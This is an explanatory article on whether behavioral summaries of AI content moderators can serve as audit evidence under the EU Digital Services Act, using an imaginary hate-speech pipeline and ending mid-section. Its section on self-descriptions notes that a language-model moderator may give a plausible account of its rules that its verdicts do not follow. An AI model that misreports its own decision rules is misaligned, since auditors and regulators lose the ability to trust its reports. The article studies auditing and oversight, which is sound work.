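# Can behavioral summaries of AI moderators serve as audit evidence under platform regulation?

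## What is a behavioral summary of an AI moderator?

An AI moderator is an automated system that decides, or recommends, whether a platform removes, restricts, labels or leaves up content. A behavioral summary is a short, readable account of how such a system decides. The phrase has no legal definition. A platform can write the summary, a language model can produce one on request, or a researcher can infer one from the moderator's past decisions.

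Interest in behavioral summaries comes largely from European law, which requires the largest platforms to explain their moderation and undergo an independent audit every year. A summary in plain prose is much easier to audit than a neural network, but it is less clear whether the summary is good evidence.

### The two laws and the people who apply them

The main law is the Digital Services Act, an EU regulation of 2022 that has applied in full since 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to very large platforms, which are online platforms and search engines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In August 2026 the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms and ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to its *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026).

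At least once a year, these companies must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, and an outside auditor must examine their compliance. The companies then publish reports on both (European Commission, *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*). The Commission supervises the very large platforms, and a breach can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Auditors sometimes rule against the companies that hire them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the site's reasons for refusing site-wide age verification and rated it non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

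The AI Act, a separate EU regulation of 2024, governs AI systems and the models inside them, regardless of who uses them. Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that the Act's transparency rules and the enforcement powers of the Commission's AI Office over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. These models include the large language models on which platforms now build some of their moderators.

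### How automated moderation works

*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes that EU law defines content moderation as what a provider does about content that is allegedly illegal or that conflicts with the provider's own terms. According to the European Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own rules. So an AI moderator nearly always applies a rule that the company wrote and can change.

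Automated moderation systems work by matching or by prediction, a distinction that *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) takes from earlier research. Matching compares a digital fingerprint of an upload with a list of known items, such as terrorist videos or copyrighted films. It needs little explanation because the item is either on the list or not. Prediction is harder to explain, and it is the main automated method for moderating hate speech, often alongside human reviewers.

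A hypothetical platform uses a fairly ordinary system to moderate hate speech (all numbers here are invented). Every new post first goes through a classifier, a model trained on old posts that people had labeled "hateful" or "acceptable". The classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1, and a high score means the post resembles the hateful examples. The platform has set two thresholds. The system immediately removes posts that score 0.90 or above. Posts that score below 0.60 stay up, and nobody reviews them.

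Posts between the two thresholds go to a language model. The model receives each post with the platform's two-page hate-speech policy and returns one of three verdicts: remove, leave up, or refer to a person. Human reviewers handle the referrals and appeals. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government report by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, explains that the reviewers' decisions often become training examples for the system.

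Engineers need new labeled examples or a new threshold to change what the classifier does, but anyone who can edit the policy text can change what the language model does. The policy text alone is not a full summary of the language model's behavior, because how the model applies words like "attack" and "dehumanizing" also depends on its training.

Platforms combine these parts in different proportions. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses language models to screen out posts that it is "highly confident" break no rule, so that reviewers can concentrate on posts more likely to break one, according to the American public radio station WYSU (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the company was also testing language-model tools for enforcement. Meta says people will still oversee the most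 consequential decisions, and MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* gives appeals against disabled accounts as an example. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* describes the company's use of language models as a pilot.

### How much of it is automated

TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review, according to Social Media Today's *TikTok continues to add users in EU* (2026). Its moderation staff for the region fell from 6,354 people in October 2024 to 3,738. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a Financial Times report that language models have already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company wants them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of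 2026.

Across the industry, records of automated moderation are inconsistent. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million statements of reasons from eight platforms for the second half of 2025 with the same companies' half-yearly reports. A statement of reasons is the notice that a platform must give users when it restricts their content and must also file in a public database. X marked nearly all its decisions as non-automated, although it took them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their half-yearly reports but classified no individual decision as fully automated. A company's two disclosures can therefore conflict on whether a machine took a given decision. The European Commission discussed such inconsistencies with platforms and national regulators on 2 December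 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

### Why the written rule and the enforced rule come apart

The imaginary platform's policy forbids every attack on people for their ethnicity or religion, but a hateful post that scores 0.55 stays up because the classifier doesn't pass on posts below its threshold of 0.60. That threshold isn't in the policy. If the platform raises its thresholds, it removes fewer innocent posts but misses more hateful ones, and lowering them does the reverse. The choice of thresholds is part of the enforced rule, and arguably the most important part.

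The trade-off is between precision, the share of removals that were right, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches. For the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues list a self-reported precision of 0.96 and recall of 0.52 for Facebook. If those figures are correct, Facebook's automated systems miss almost half of the posts that break its rules. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content and an accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, of 0.99. The low recall may reflect how YouTube counted, but both figures can be true. If one post in a hundred breaks the rules, a system that removes nothing is right 99% of the time.

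TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in that half-year were correct, according to Social Media Today. This figure measures precision, so it doesn't show how much the system missed. If the rate holds for the roughly 105 million uploads TikTok removed automatically in those six months, about 2.5 million of the removals were mistakes.

The two rules can also differ because of the training data. The imaginary classifier has only been given labeled posts, never the policy itself. If the labelers worked fast and marked every post containing a slur as hateful, the classifier will give high scores to posts that quote a slur to condemn it, even if the policy expressly permits them.

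Papaevangelou and Votta found that platforms applied 99% of their decisions uniformly across the European Economic Area, and they point out that automated moderation performs worst in languages with little text online. Human reviewers cannot easily make up for this weakness. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found that Facebook and Instagram together have 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators but only three for Estonian, two for Latvian and one for Maltese. Platforms must break down the accuracy of their systems by official EU language, but only four of the eight in the study by Trujillo and colleagues did so, and X covered just 7 of the 24 languages.

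Finally, a platform can change its AI moderator without changing its public rules, by retraining a classifier, replacing a language model or moving a threshold. Enforcement can also shift a great deal within a year. The Danish report cites an analysis by the organization Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, after changing its policies and approach. A description of Instagram's moderation from January 2025 would probably have misled a reader that December.

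Appeals give a rough idea of how often the outcome is wrong by the platform's own standards. According to the European Commission, users have contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal procedures since the Act began to apply, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. People mostly appeal decisions they think are mistaken, so the error rate across all decisions should be well below 30%. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that the Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court dispute body, also judged platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases.

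### Three kinds of summary

A user of the imaginary platform writes a nine-word post that quotes an ethnic slur and calls the slur disgusting. The AI moderator removes the post. Someone who wants to know how the moderator treats such posts could consult three accounts of its behavior.

The **written policy** is the set of rules the platform says the moderator applies: its public terms, its internal guidelines and the instructions it gives a model. This platform's policy forbids slurs except when people quote them to condemn them, so under the policy the post should have stayed up. The policy records what the company intends, and the company could have written it before the moderator made its first decision.

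A **self-description** is a model's account of its own rules, given when asked. When an auditor asks the language model in the middle of the pipeline how it decides, it answers that it considers who the target is, whether the writer endorses the slur, and whether the post is satire. That answer also suggests that the post should have stayed up. But the model generates the answer as it does any other text, and may produce a plausible version of the policy whether or not its verdicts follow it. The classifier cannot answer questions, and on this platform the classifier removed the post, with a score of 0.93.

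**Extracted rules** are a simple model, or a list of rules, fitted to the moderator's observed decisions or internal states. For example, a researcher collects 10,000 posts with the decision on each and looks for the shortest set of rules that reproduces most of the decisions. One of the resulting rules is to remove any post that contains a listed slur and has fewer than twenty words. This rule predicts what happened to the nine-word post and describes a pattern missing from the other two accounts. However, word count may only correlate with whatever the classifier responds to, and the rule could fail on Estonian posts if the sample contained none.

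The example favors extracted rules because it was built around a gap between policy and practice. In a well-run system, all three accounts might agree.

### What a behavioral summary is not

Platforms already publish or send out several documents about moderation, but most serve a different purpose from a behavioral summary. A transparency report contains counts. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026), very large platforms publish one every six months on a standard template, with figures by category of content, country and month, the share of automated decisions and indicators of their accuracy. If the imaginary platform reported 400,000 removals for hate speech, a reader would still not know what happens to a quoted slur. The counts can also be vague. The Danish report found that Snapchat placed 91% of its own-initiative decisions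 in an unclear "other" category. The template does include a sheet for free text, where a platform could put a short behavioral summary.

A statement of reasons covers one decision. The version in the public database follows a form with 35 attributes, and every published statement indicates whether the decision was automated, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026). The Act requires the reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* points out that this standard has no benchmark, and cites earlier research in which most statements mentioned only a breach of the platform's terms. Even a few million such statements do not show how the moderator decides, because the database contains neither the posts nor any way to link a statement to its post. An outsider therefore cannot use it to extract the kind of rules that caught the nine-word post.

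A model card is general documentation that a developer publishes with a model. It covers the model's intended uses, some details of its training, test results, and known limits. Two platforms with opposite rules on slurs could run the same language model, and the model card would be the same for both.

### The attraction for auditors

TikTok's automated systems removed more than half a million uploads a day in the EU in the first half of 2026. An auditor who spent one minute on each removal would need roughly 800 years of full-time work to review them all, without looking at any of the posts that stayed up. Inspecting the moderator itself helps little, because a large model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. An auditor can draw samples and run tests, but somebody must first state what the system is supposed to do so that the tests can confirm or refute it. A behavioral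 summary provides that statement in a form that a lawyer, an engineer and a regulator can all read.

EU rules define audit evidence broadly, so whether an auditor may use a behavioral summary is mostly a legal question. How much weight it deserves depends on its fidelity, meaning how often the summary gives the same decision as the moderator when applied to the same content. An auditor of the imaginary platform who had only the policy and the self-description would report that the moderator spares people who quote a slur to condemn it, and would be wrong about the nine-word post.

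## What does EU law count as audit evidence?

EU law lets an auditor use almost any information as evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of very large platforms, defines audit evidence in Article 2(6) as any information an auditor uses to support its findings, conclusions and opinion. It lists documents, databases, IT systems, interviews and tests as example sources and excludes nothing. An auditor may therefore use a platform's written policy, a model's self-description or a set of extracted rules.

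Platforms must give auditors something close to a behavioral summary. Before the audit begins, Article 5 requires them to provide "explanations of relevant algorithmic systems and their interactions", a description of their internal controls, and the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance. The imaginary platform would have to explain how its classifier, its two thresholds and its language model work together.

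Article 11 is stricter, requiring the evidence behind a conclusion to be relevant, sufficient to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion, and reliable in the auditor's professional judgment. A summary can fail any of these requirements. An accurate account of the language model is irrelevant to posts that the classifier removes by itself. Rules that a researcher extracted from English posts are insufficient for a conclusion about Estonian ones. The written policy is a poor record of what the moderator does, although it reliably shows what the company wants.

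The law does not specify how much evidence is enough. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission judges this case by case, so auditors have wide discretion and may apply the same duty quite differently.

### When a summary is a misstatement

A summary that doesn't match the moderator may be a misstatement. Article 2(7) defines a misstatement as any omission, misrepresentation or error, intentional or not, in what the platform declares or provides to the auditor. If the imaginary platform tells its auditor that the moderator leaves up slurs that people quote to condemn them, that is an error, because the moderator removed the nine-word post. If the platform doesn't mention that posts scoring below 0.60 stay up without review, that is an omission. An engineer who believes that the policy describes the system can still make a misstatement.

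The definition also covers the testing environment, such as a copy of the system that the platform sets up for the auditor's experiments. If the copy removes posts at a score of 0.95 instead of 0.90, the platform has made a misstatement even if all its documents are accurate. The nine-word post scored 0.93, so the copy would pass it to the language model, which might well leave it up. If it did, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the summary was right.

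Only information and test systems that the platform provides can contain a misstatement in this sense. If an independent researcher extracts the wrong rules from the moderator's decisions, the platform has misstated nothing, but an auditor who relies on those rules may still reach a wrong conclusion. Self-descriptions are harder to classify because the platform provides the model but no employee wrote the answer. The regulation does not make clear whether a false answer is an error in the testing environment.

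### The three audit risks

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor reaches an incorrect conclusion about the platform's compliance. The European Commission divides it into inherent, control and detection risk. Article 9 requires auditors to analyze all three for every obligation before they start, and to update the analysis when new evidence materially changes it.

Inherent risk is the risk of non-compliance that comes from the service and the type of obligation. It is high for hate-speech moderation because whether a slur is an attack depends on context, and users write in dozens of languages. Control risk is the risk that the platform's own checks fail to prevent a misstatement or to catch and correct it in time. It is high if nobody at the platform compares the summary with real decisions after engineers retrain the classifier. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses a relevant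 misstatement. Reading the summary and interviewing its author does little to reduce this risk.

The regulation has no formula for combining these risks, but some made-up numbers show how they interact. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a moderator of this kind removes quoted slurs that it should leave up, a 40% chance that the platform's checks miss the problem, and a 90% chance that an auditor who only reads documents misses it too. The chance that the problem exists and nobody notices is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 18%. If the auditor also submits test posts, and this cuts the auditor's chance of missing the problem to 10%, the total falls to 2%. The auditor cannot change how the system worked or how well the platform checked it during the past year, so the auditor can lower the total only by auditing better.

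### How much error is tolerable, and how sure the auditor must be

The materiality threshold is the point beyond which deviations or misstatements, alone or added together, would reasonably change the auditor's conclusion. Auditors must set it, in numbers or in words, before they begin their procedures and describe it in the audit report.

One wrongly removed post would rarely be material. But suppose the platform removed 400,000 posts for hate speech during the audited year, and 12,000 of them quoted a slur to condemn it. If the platform's summary has no other faults, it is wrong about 3% of removals. An auditor with a 5% threshold would accept it. An auditor who required the summary to be right about every type of speech the policy expressly protects would reject it. Both thresholds seem compatible with the regulation, and the choice between them would probably matter more than the exact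 percentage.

The auditor must reach each conclusion with reasonable assurance, which the European Commission defines as a high but not absolute level. The Commission explains in recital 4 that the auditor should be highly confident that no misstatement went undetected. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, and they help people interpret the law but create no duties.

The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023) reports that everyone who commented on the level of assurance during the consultations wanted this level, though some auditors and platforms warned that it would be hard to reach, especially in the first audit. Some platforms also asked for an audit of their compliance at a single point in time, but the Commission made each audit start where the previous one ended, so that there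 are no gaps between them.

A summary therefore must be accurate for the whole audited period. If the imaginary platform wrote its summary in March and lowered a threshold in June, the auditor needs a second summary, or evidence that the change made no material difference. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why in the report. A negative conclusion on even one obligation makes the overall opinion negative.

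Documents alone are unlikely to provide this level of assurance. *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in Compact by KPMG auditors, distinguishes substantive testing, which can support reasonable assurance, from reviews of controls and documentation, which support only the lower level of limited assurance. The article discusses a fictional loan system under the AI Act, and its classification doesn't bind platform auditors. Still, if accountants apply the same distinction to an AI moderator, reading even a well-written summary would not be enough.

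### What the auditor has to test

The European Commission distinguishes between tests and substantive analytical procedures. A test is a measurement, experiment or other check. For example, an auditor could submit 200 posts that quote slurs and record what the moderator does with each. In a substantive analytical procedure, the auditor assesses information to infer whether the platform complies. For example, the auditor could check whether removal rates in different languages are consistent with the summary.

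Article 10(5) sets the minimum for every audit. Auditors must test and analyze the platform's internal controls, the measures it uses to monitor and ensure its own compliance. If the imaginary platform says its staff re-examine 500 removals every week, the auditor has to find out whether they do and whether they catch mistakes. Auditors must also analyze compliance with each obligation, including the role of algorithmic systems.

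Auditors must test the algorithmic systems only if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary. Articles 13 and 14 repeat this condition for the duties to assess and reduce risks. In principle, an auditor could compare a summary with logs and statistics, find nothing suspicious, and finish the audit without submitting any posts to the AI moderator.

The recitals are more demanding. Recital 28 calls for particular attention to the methods for auditing algorithmic systems, including those that moderate content. Recital 29 recommends examining logs and observing how the platform develops, tests and monitors its systems. According to recital 30, audit methods for algorithmic systems "should include tests", such as experiments in a simulated environment, adversarial tests on the live service, and independent reproduction of the platform's accuracy figures. If the imaginary platform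 says that 96% of its removals are correct, the auditor would draw a fresh sample, have people label the posts, and recalculate the percentage.

Recital 25 covers systems that change often and applications that use large language models. For these applications, the auditor should first assess the platform's controls and then choose tests based on how robust those controls are. If the controls are weak, incomplete or inconclusive, the auditor should combine several methods, including tests of the system. Under Recital 27, however, auditors are expected to run tests only "in certain cases", which fits the narrower wording of Article 10(5).

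### The dispute over compulsory testing

In its reading of the regulation, the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* finds that tests of algorithms are optional in principle, but predicts that audits will usually include them. European Commission officials defended the flexible approach in the explanatory memorandum, arguing that auditors needed room to develop good practice in a new field. Civil society groups stressed that audits had to be robust, complete and detailed to hold platforms to account, while some large audit firms preferred to apply their existing standards.

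Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, objects to using the reasonable-doubts condition as an excuse not to examine algorithms. He notes that Article 10(5) lists what audits must include "at least", so auditors may run tests even when they have no doubts. He also thinks doubts should arise easily, for example about recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see, because researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have already reported many problems with them. Under Article 10(4), outside indications of risk count as grounds for doubt, and those listed are mainly official reports and guidance. Holznagel would add the opening of an investigation and substantial criticism from affected groups. The list leaves room for these additions because it begins with "in particular".

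Before the first audit reports came out, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) worried in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional auditors' habit of standardizing would suppress more ambitious methods. Solarova and colleagues also see a danger in very rigid standards, which could not adapt to different platforms or to changes in their algorithms.

The text does not support a general duty to test every algorithm, because such a duty would make the condition about doubts pointless. But Article 10(1) requires methods that reduce audit risk enough for reasonable assurance, and an auditor probably could not do that for an AI moderator without testing it. Auditors can also easily find grounds for doubt, such as platforms' contradictory records of automation and the many decisions they reverse on appeal.

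Because tests depend on the auditor's doubts, a clear, confident behavioral summary may remove the auditor's reason to test the moderator, even if the summary is inaccurate.

### Why direct evidence ranks higher

The regulation leaves auditors to use their professional judgment about whether evidence is reliable, and accountants follow established standards when they do this. The four early audit reports that Solarova and colleagues studied, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all used ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. Its techniques for gathering evidence come from ISA 500, the standard on evidence in financial audits. Auditors inspect records, observe procedures, question staff, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat procedures themselves. EU law doesn't require platform auditors to follow either standard.

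The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes both. In the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, it offers four generalizations about reliability:

- Evidence from outside the company is more reliable.
- Evidence from inside the company is more reliable when the related controls work.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly or by inference.
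- Evidence in a document is more reliable than an oral statement.

All four have exceptions. For example, an outside source may be ignorant or biased. The IAASB's example of direct evidence is watching a control operate, as opposed to asking someone about it.

Direct evidence ranks higher because a company's statement can be wrong for more reasons. Its writer may not know how the system behaves, may describe how it should behave, or may want to make it look good. An auditor who submits a post and sees the moderator remove it doesn't have to rule out these problems, and mainly needs to know that the test system matches the live one.

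A company's explanation of its own system can be misleading. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to some accounts that had never commented on anything. The explanation looked plausible, and only someone who knew the accounts' history could tell it was false. An audit that uses such explanations to check the system that produced them is circular.

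The IAASB treats written representations, the formal statements that auditors request from a company's management, as necessary but never sufficient on their own. They cannot replace other evidence that the auditor could reasonably expect to find, and even a reliable representation does not reduce the amount of other evidence the auditor needs. Similarly, under India's counterpart to ISA 500, which TaxGuru reproduces, questioning staff is ordinarily not enough on its own to show that there is no material misstatement or that a control works.

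By these standards, the imaginary platform's written policy benefits from being a document, but it comes from inside the company and is only indirect evidence of how the moderator decides. The self-description is direct evidence only of what the model answers, even though the auditor questions the model personally. As evidence of how the model decides, it is closer to an interview with an employee, and asking fifty times would add little, since more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Extracted rules are stronger if the auditor collects the decisions and fits the rules. If the platform does this, the rules are another company statement, although the auditor can check them by repeating the analysis.

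The IAASB also notes that auditors usually gain more assurance when different sources or types of evidence agree, and must investigate further when they conflict. The policy and the model's self-description agree that the nine-word post should have stayed up, but this adds little assurance because the model receives the policy with every post and may be repeating it. The decision to remove the post conflicts with both, and the auditor would have to find out why.

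The IAASB is revising ISA 500. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* include a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment. The board is accepting comments on the *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) until 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027. The revised standard will apply to financial audits but will probably also influence how accounting firms audit platforms.

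### Four uses of a summary

How reliable a summary must be depends on what the auditor does with it. The least risky option is to treat it as the platform's assertion and test it. Suppose a platform asserts that its moderator leaves up posts that quote slurs to condemn them. The auditor then looks for evidence for and against that assertion. The summary can be false without spoiling the audit, because the auditor is trying to find out whether it is true. But it has to be precise, because no test could refute a vague statement like "our systems consider context".

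Even a true assertion does not establish that the platform obeys the law, since an AI moderator could behave exactly as its summary describes and still break the law. Auditors must base their criteria on information that includes the platform's own benchmarks, and Holznagel warns that they may end up checking compliance with the company's interpretation of the Digital Services Act instead of the Act itself.

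An auditor can also use a summary as an explanation that guides testing, in which case the conclusion depends on the test results. To check the extracted rule about slurs in posts of fewer than twenty words, the auditor could write similar posts of 9, 19, 21 and 40 words and see where the decisions change. If the rule is wrong, the auditor wastes a few tests. Gaps are more dangerous, because an auditor who follows a summary that omits Estonian may never test an Estonian post.

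A summary is evidence of an internal control only if it is part of a process that compares it with the moderator's decisions. The platform might write a new summary after each retraining, check it against decisions on 1,000 recent posts and investigate every mismatch. The dated summaries and records of mismatches would be evidence that the platform monitors its moderator. The auditor would still have to test this control, perhaps by repeating one month's comparison. The IAASB requires more than questioning the responsible staff, and an auditor who relies on a control needs evidence that it works in practice. A good control reduces control risk and may justify fewer tests elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that the moderator's decisions complied with the law.

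An auditor cannot conclude from a summary alone that the moderator meets a legal duty. No provision expressly forbids using a summary as proof of compliance, but Article 10(5) requires the auditor to test controls and analyze compliance regardless of what the platform writes. A summary can help support a conclusion if other evidence shows that it matched the moderator's decisions throughout the audited period.

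A summary is closest to proof when a platform must publish an explanation, because the published text shows that the platform has published something. But where the law requires public reporting, Article 10(6) requires the auditor to check that the information has no material error or omission that could make it misleading. If the imaginary platform had to report publicly how it treats quoted slurs, its policy would show that it had reported something, but 12,000 wrongly removed posts would be a good reason to call the report misleading.

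## Which Digital Services Act duties could a summary help to meet?

The yearly audit covers every obligation in Chapter III of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). A behavioral summary helps most with obligations that require a platform to explain its AI moderator. It helps much less with those that require the platform to show that the moderator works well, treats users fairly or does no harm to society, because a summary can be accurate even when the rules it describes are bad.

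### Explaining the rules and applying them

Article 14(1) requires platforms to describe in their terms "any policies, procedures, measures and tools" they use to moderate content, "including algorithmic decision-making, and human review". The language must be plain and unambiguous. A behavioral summary suits this duty better than it suits any other in the Act. The imaginary platform could write that a classifier scores every new post for hate speech, the system immediately removes posts with very high scores, a language model checks posts in the middle range against the policy, and people handle referrals and appeals. This description would cover the automated part of the process, but the platform would still have to explain its complaints procedure.

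Article 14 doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. The thresholds of 0.60 and 0.90 are arguably part of the platform's "procedures", but users would learn little from numbers on an internal scale, and publishing the exact rule would help people evade it. Users would also learn almost nothing from a sentence like "we use technology to detect harmful content". A reasonable test is whether people who quote slurs could learn from the text that a machine may remove their posts before anyone reads them.

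The description also has to stay accurate. Platforms must tell users about significant changes to the terms, but if engineers lower the threshold for immediate removal from 0.90 to 0.70, the phrase "very high scores" may no longer be accurate, even though nobody has edited it.

Article 14(5) also requires very large platforms to publish a "concise" summary of their terms, including the user's options for redress. This summary condenses a contract, and it can be good without describing how the moderator behaves.

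Article 14(4) requires platforms to enforce their restrictions "in a diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard for users' fundamental rights. A summary can't establish that a platform does this, because that also depends on how carefully the platform looks for mistakes and whether a milder measure would have worked.

But a summary can reveal a breach. The extracted rule removes any post with a listed slur and fewer than twenty words, though length has little to do with whether a post attacks anyone. If an auditor confirmed on new posts that the moderator follows this rule, that would be strong evidence that enforcement isn't objective. The platform would also struggle to defend the rule as proportionate, since it could have sent short posts to the language model instead of removing them. A summary written by the platform is the least likely to mention such a rule.

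### Describing automated moderation in public reports

Under Article 15(1)(e), a transparency report must contain a "qualitative description" of any automated moderation, its precise purposes, indicators of its accuracy, its possible rate of error, and any safeguards. A behavioral summary can serve as the description, state the purposes, and mention safeguards such as human review. The accuracy and the error rate are measurements, so the platform has to get them elsewhere.

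Fidelity measures how closely a summary matches the moderator's decisions, and accuracy measures how often those decisions are right. Suppose a researcher's extracted rules reproduce all 400,000 of the imaginary platform's hate-speech removals, including 12,000 that were mistakes. The rules' fidelity on removals is 100%, but the moderator's precision is only 97%.

If people apply the written policy correctly, it is always right by the platform's own standards, so it agrees with the moderator on 388,000 of the 400,000 removals. Its fidelity on removals is therefore 97%, the same as the moderator's precision. Low fidelity for the written policy means that the moderator is making mistakes, whereas for extracted rules it means that the researcher has failed to capture what the moderator does, which may be right or wrong. An auditor who finds "97%" in a report needs to know which two things the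 platform compared.

Under Article 42(2), very large platforms, though not search engines, must also break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language and report the staff they assign to moderation in each one. An overall figure can hide a serious problem in a language with few removals. If 95% of 300,000 English removals are correct but only 70% of 2,000 Estonian removals are, the combined figure is still 94.8%.

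A summary can't replace the breakdown by language, because a rule about slurs may read the same in every language but work badly in some. Once the figures are available, a summary may help explain them. For example, rules extracted from Estonian posts might show that the platform's list of slurs contains an ordinary Estonian word.

### The standard reporting template

Article 15(3) allows the European Commission to prescribe the form and content of transparency reports. The Commission did so in Implementing Regulation 2024/2835, which it says has been in force since 1 July 2025 and standardizes the reports' format, content and reporting periods. The purpose is to let readers compare platforms' figures, such as the number of removals in the same category over the same six months.

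The Act requires platforms to report, and the template sets out how. A completed template shows that a platform has used the right form, but the figures in it may still be wrong. The Commission expects the data to be complete, accurate and comparable.

Prose is harder to standardize than numbers. A platform could complete the free-text sheet with a precise account of its classifier and thresholds or with slogans, so an auditor would have to judge whether the text described how the platform moderates content.

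An auditor who has a summary can still use the template to check it against the platform's figures. If the imaginary platform writes that people make most of its hate-speech decisions, but reports that 90% of those decisions in the same half-year were fully automated, at least one of the two statements must be wrong.

### Giving reasons for one decision

Article 17 requires a "clear and specific" statement of reasons whenever a platform restricts content for being illegal or against its terms. The duty covers removals, demotions, suspended payments and suspended accounts, with an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content. The statement must give the facts and circumstances behind the decision and disclose any use of automated means. If the platform relies on its terms, it must identify the rule and explain why the content violates it.

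A behavioral summary can't by itself tell users what the platform objected to in their posts, because it would be identical for every user. The person who called a slur disgusting needs an explanation specific to those nine words.

In that case the platform can't honestly give both the real cause of the removal and a valid ground for it, because the decision was a mistake. The classifier removed the post because it scored 0.93, but a score doesn't explain why the post would break the policy. The natural explanation under the policy would be that the post attacked an ethnic group, which it did not. If the platform copies a paragraph from its policy, the user receives a fluent explanation that has little to do with why the classifier removed the post.

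An auditor could use a summary to check whether statements of reasons disclose the facts the platform relied on. For example, the auditor might sample 500 hate-speech removals and find that every statement mentions an attack on an ethnic or religious group, while the summary's extracted rules predict the same removals from post length and a list of slurs. That mismatch would cast doubt on whether the statements disclose those facts.

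A summary may also help users appeal. The information they receive must reasonably allow them to seek redress, and a user who learns from a summary that the classifier handles quotations badly has a better idea of what to argue.

Article 17 doesn't cover posts that the moderator wrongly leaves up, but Article 16 requires platforms to tell people who report illegal content what they decided and whether they used automated means.

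### Explaining the system to a regulator

Under Article 40(3), very large platforms must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithmic systems when asked by the Commission or by the national regulator in the country where the company is established. A behavioral summary can cover much of the logic and functioning. For the imaginary platform, it would describe what the classifier does, where the thresholds are and when the language model takes over.

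Design includes choices that don't show in the decisions, such as why the platform uses two models or how it instructed the people who labeled the training posts. Explaining the testing requires records, because the regulator would want to know which tests the platform ran, in which languages, with what results, and what it did about the failures. An account of the rule without test results would be incomplete.

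The platform can be more candid in its explanation to the regulator than in its public terms. Regulators must take due account of trade secrets and the security of the service, so fear of helping people evade moderation is a poor reason to withhold the thresholds. The regulator can also demand data under Article 40(1) and check the explanation against it.

An auditor has little to examine under this duty unless a regulator has asked for an explanation. In that case, the auditor can compare the explanation with the public terms and with what the platform told the auditor. The three may differ in detail, but they should describe the same system.

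### Risk assessment and mitigation

Article 34 requires very large platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks in the Union" that come from the design, functioning or use of their services. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and people's well-being. Platforms must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and account for regional and linguistic differences.

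The systemic risks covered by Article 34 are effects on people and society, and the moderator's decision rule is only one possible cause. Article 34(2) lists content moderation systems among the factors a platform must consider, along with recommender systems, advertising systems, data practices, and the platform's terms and their enforcement. A behavioral summary is therefore one input to a risk assessment.

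A company that doesn't know why its AI moderator removes posts can hardly judge whether the moderator suppresses lawful speech. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes a report in which EU regulators warned that excessive moderation can harm freedom of expression. The regulators concluded that AI in content moderation "may both represent a risk factor and a mitigation measure". They also found that companies did not fully understand why their recommender systems had removed particular pieces of content.

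A platform must assess risks every year and before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Before launch, a new moderator has made no live decisions to summarize, but the platform can run it on old posts and extract rules from those decisions. The platform must keep the documents supporting each assessment for at least three years, and these would include dated summaries and their test results.

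### An accurate rule that creates a systemic risk

Suppose the imaginary platform drops its exception for quoted slurs and rewrites its policy to match the classifier. The system now removes every post that contains a listed slur and has fewer than twenty words. The written policy, the self-description and the extracted rules all agree and predict every decision on such posts, so the summary has perfect fidelity.

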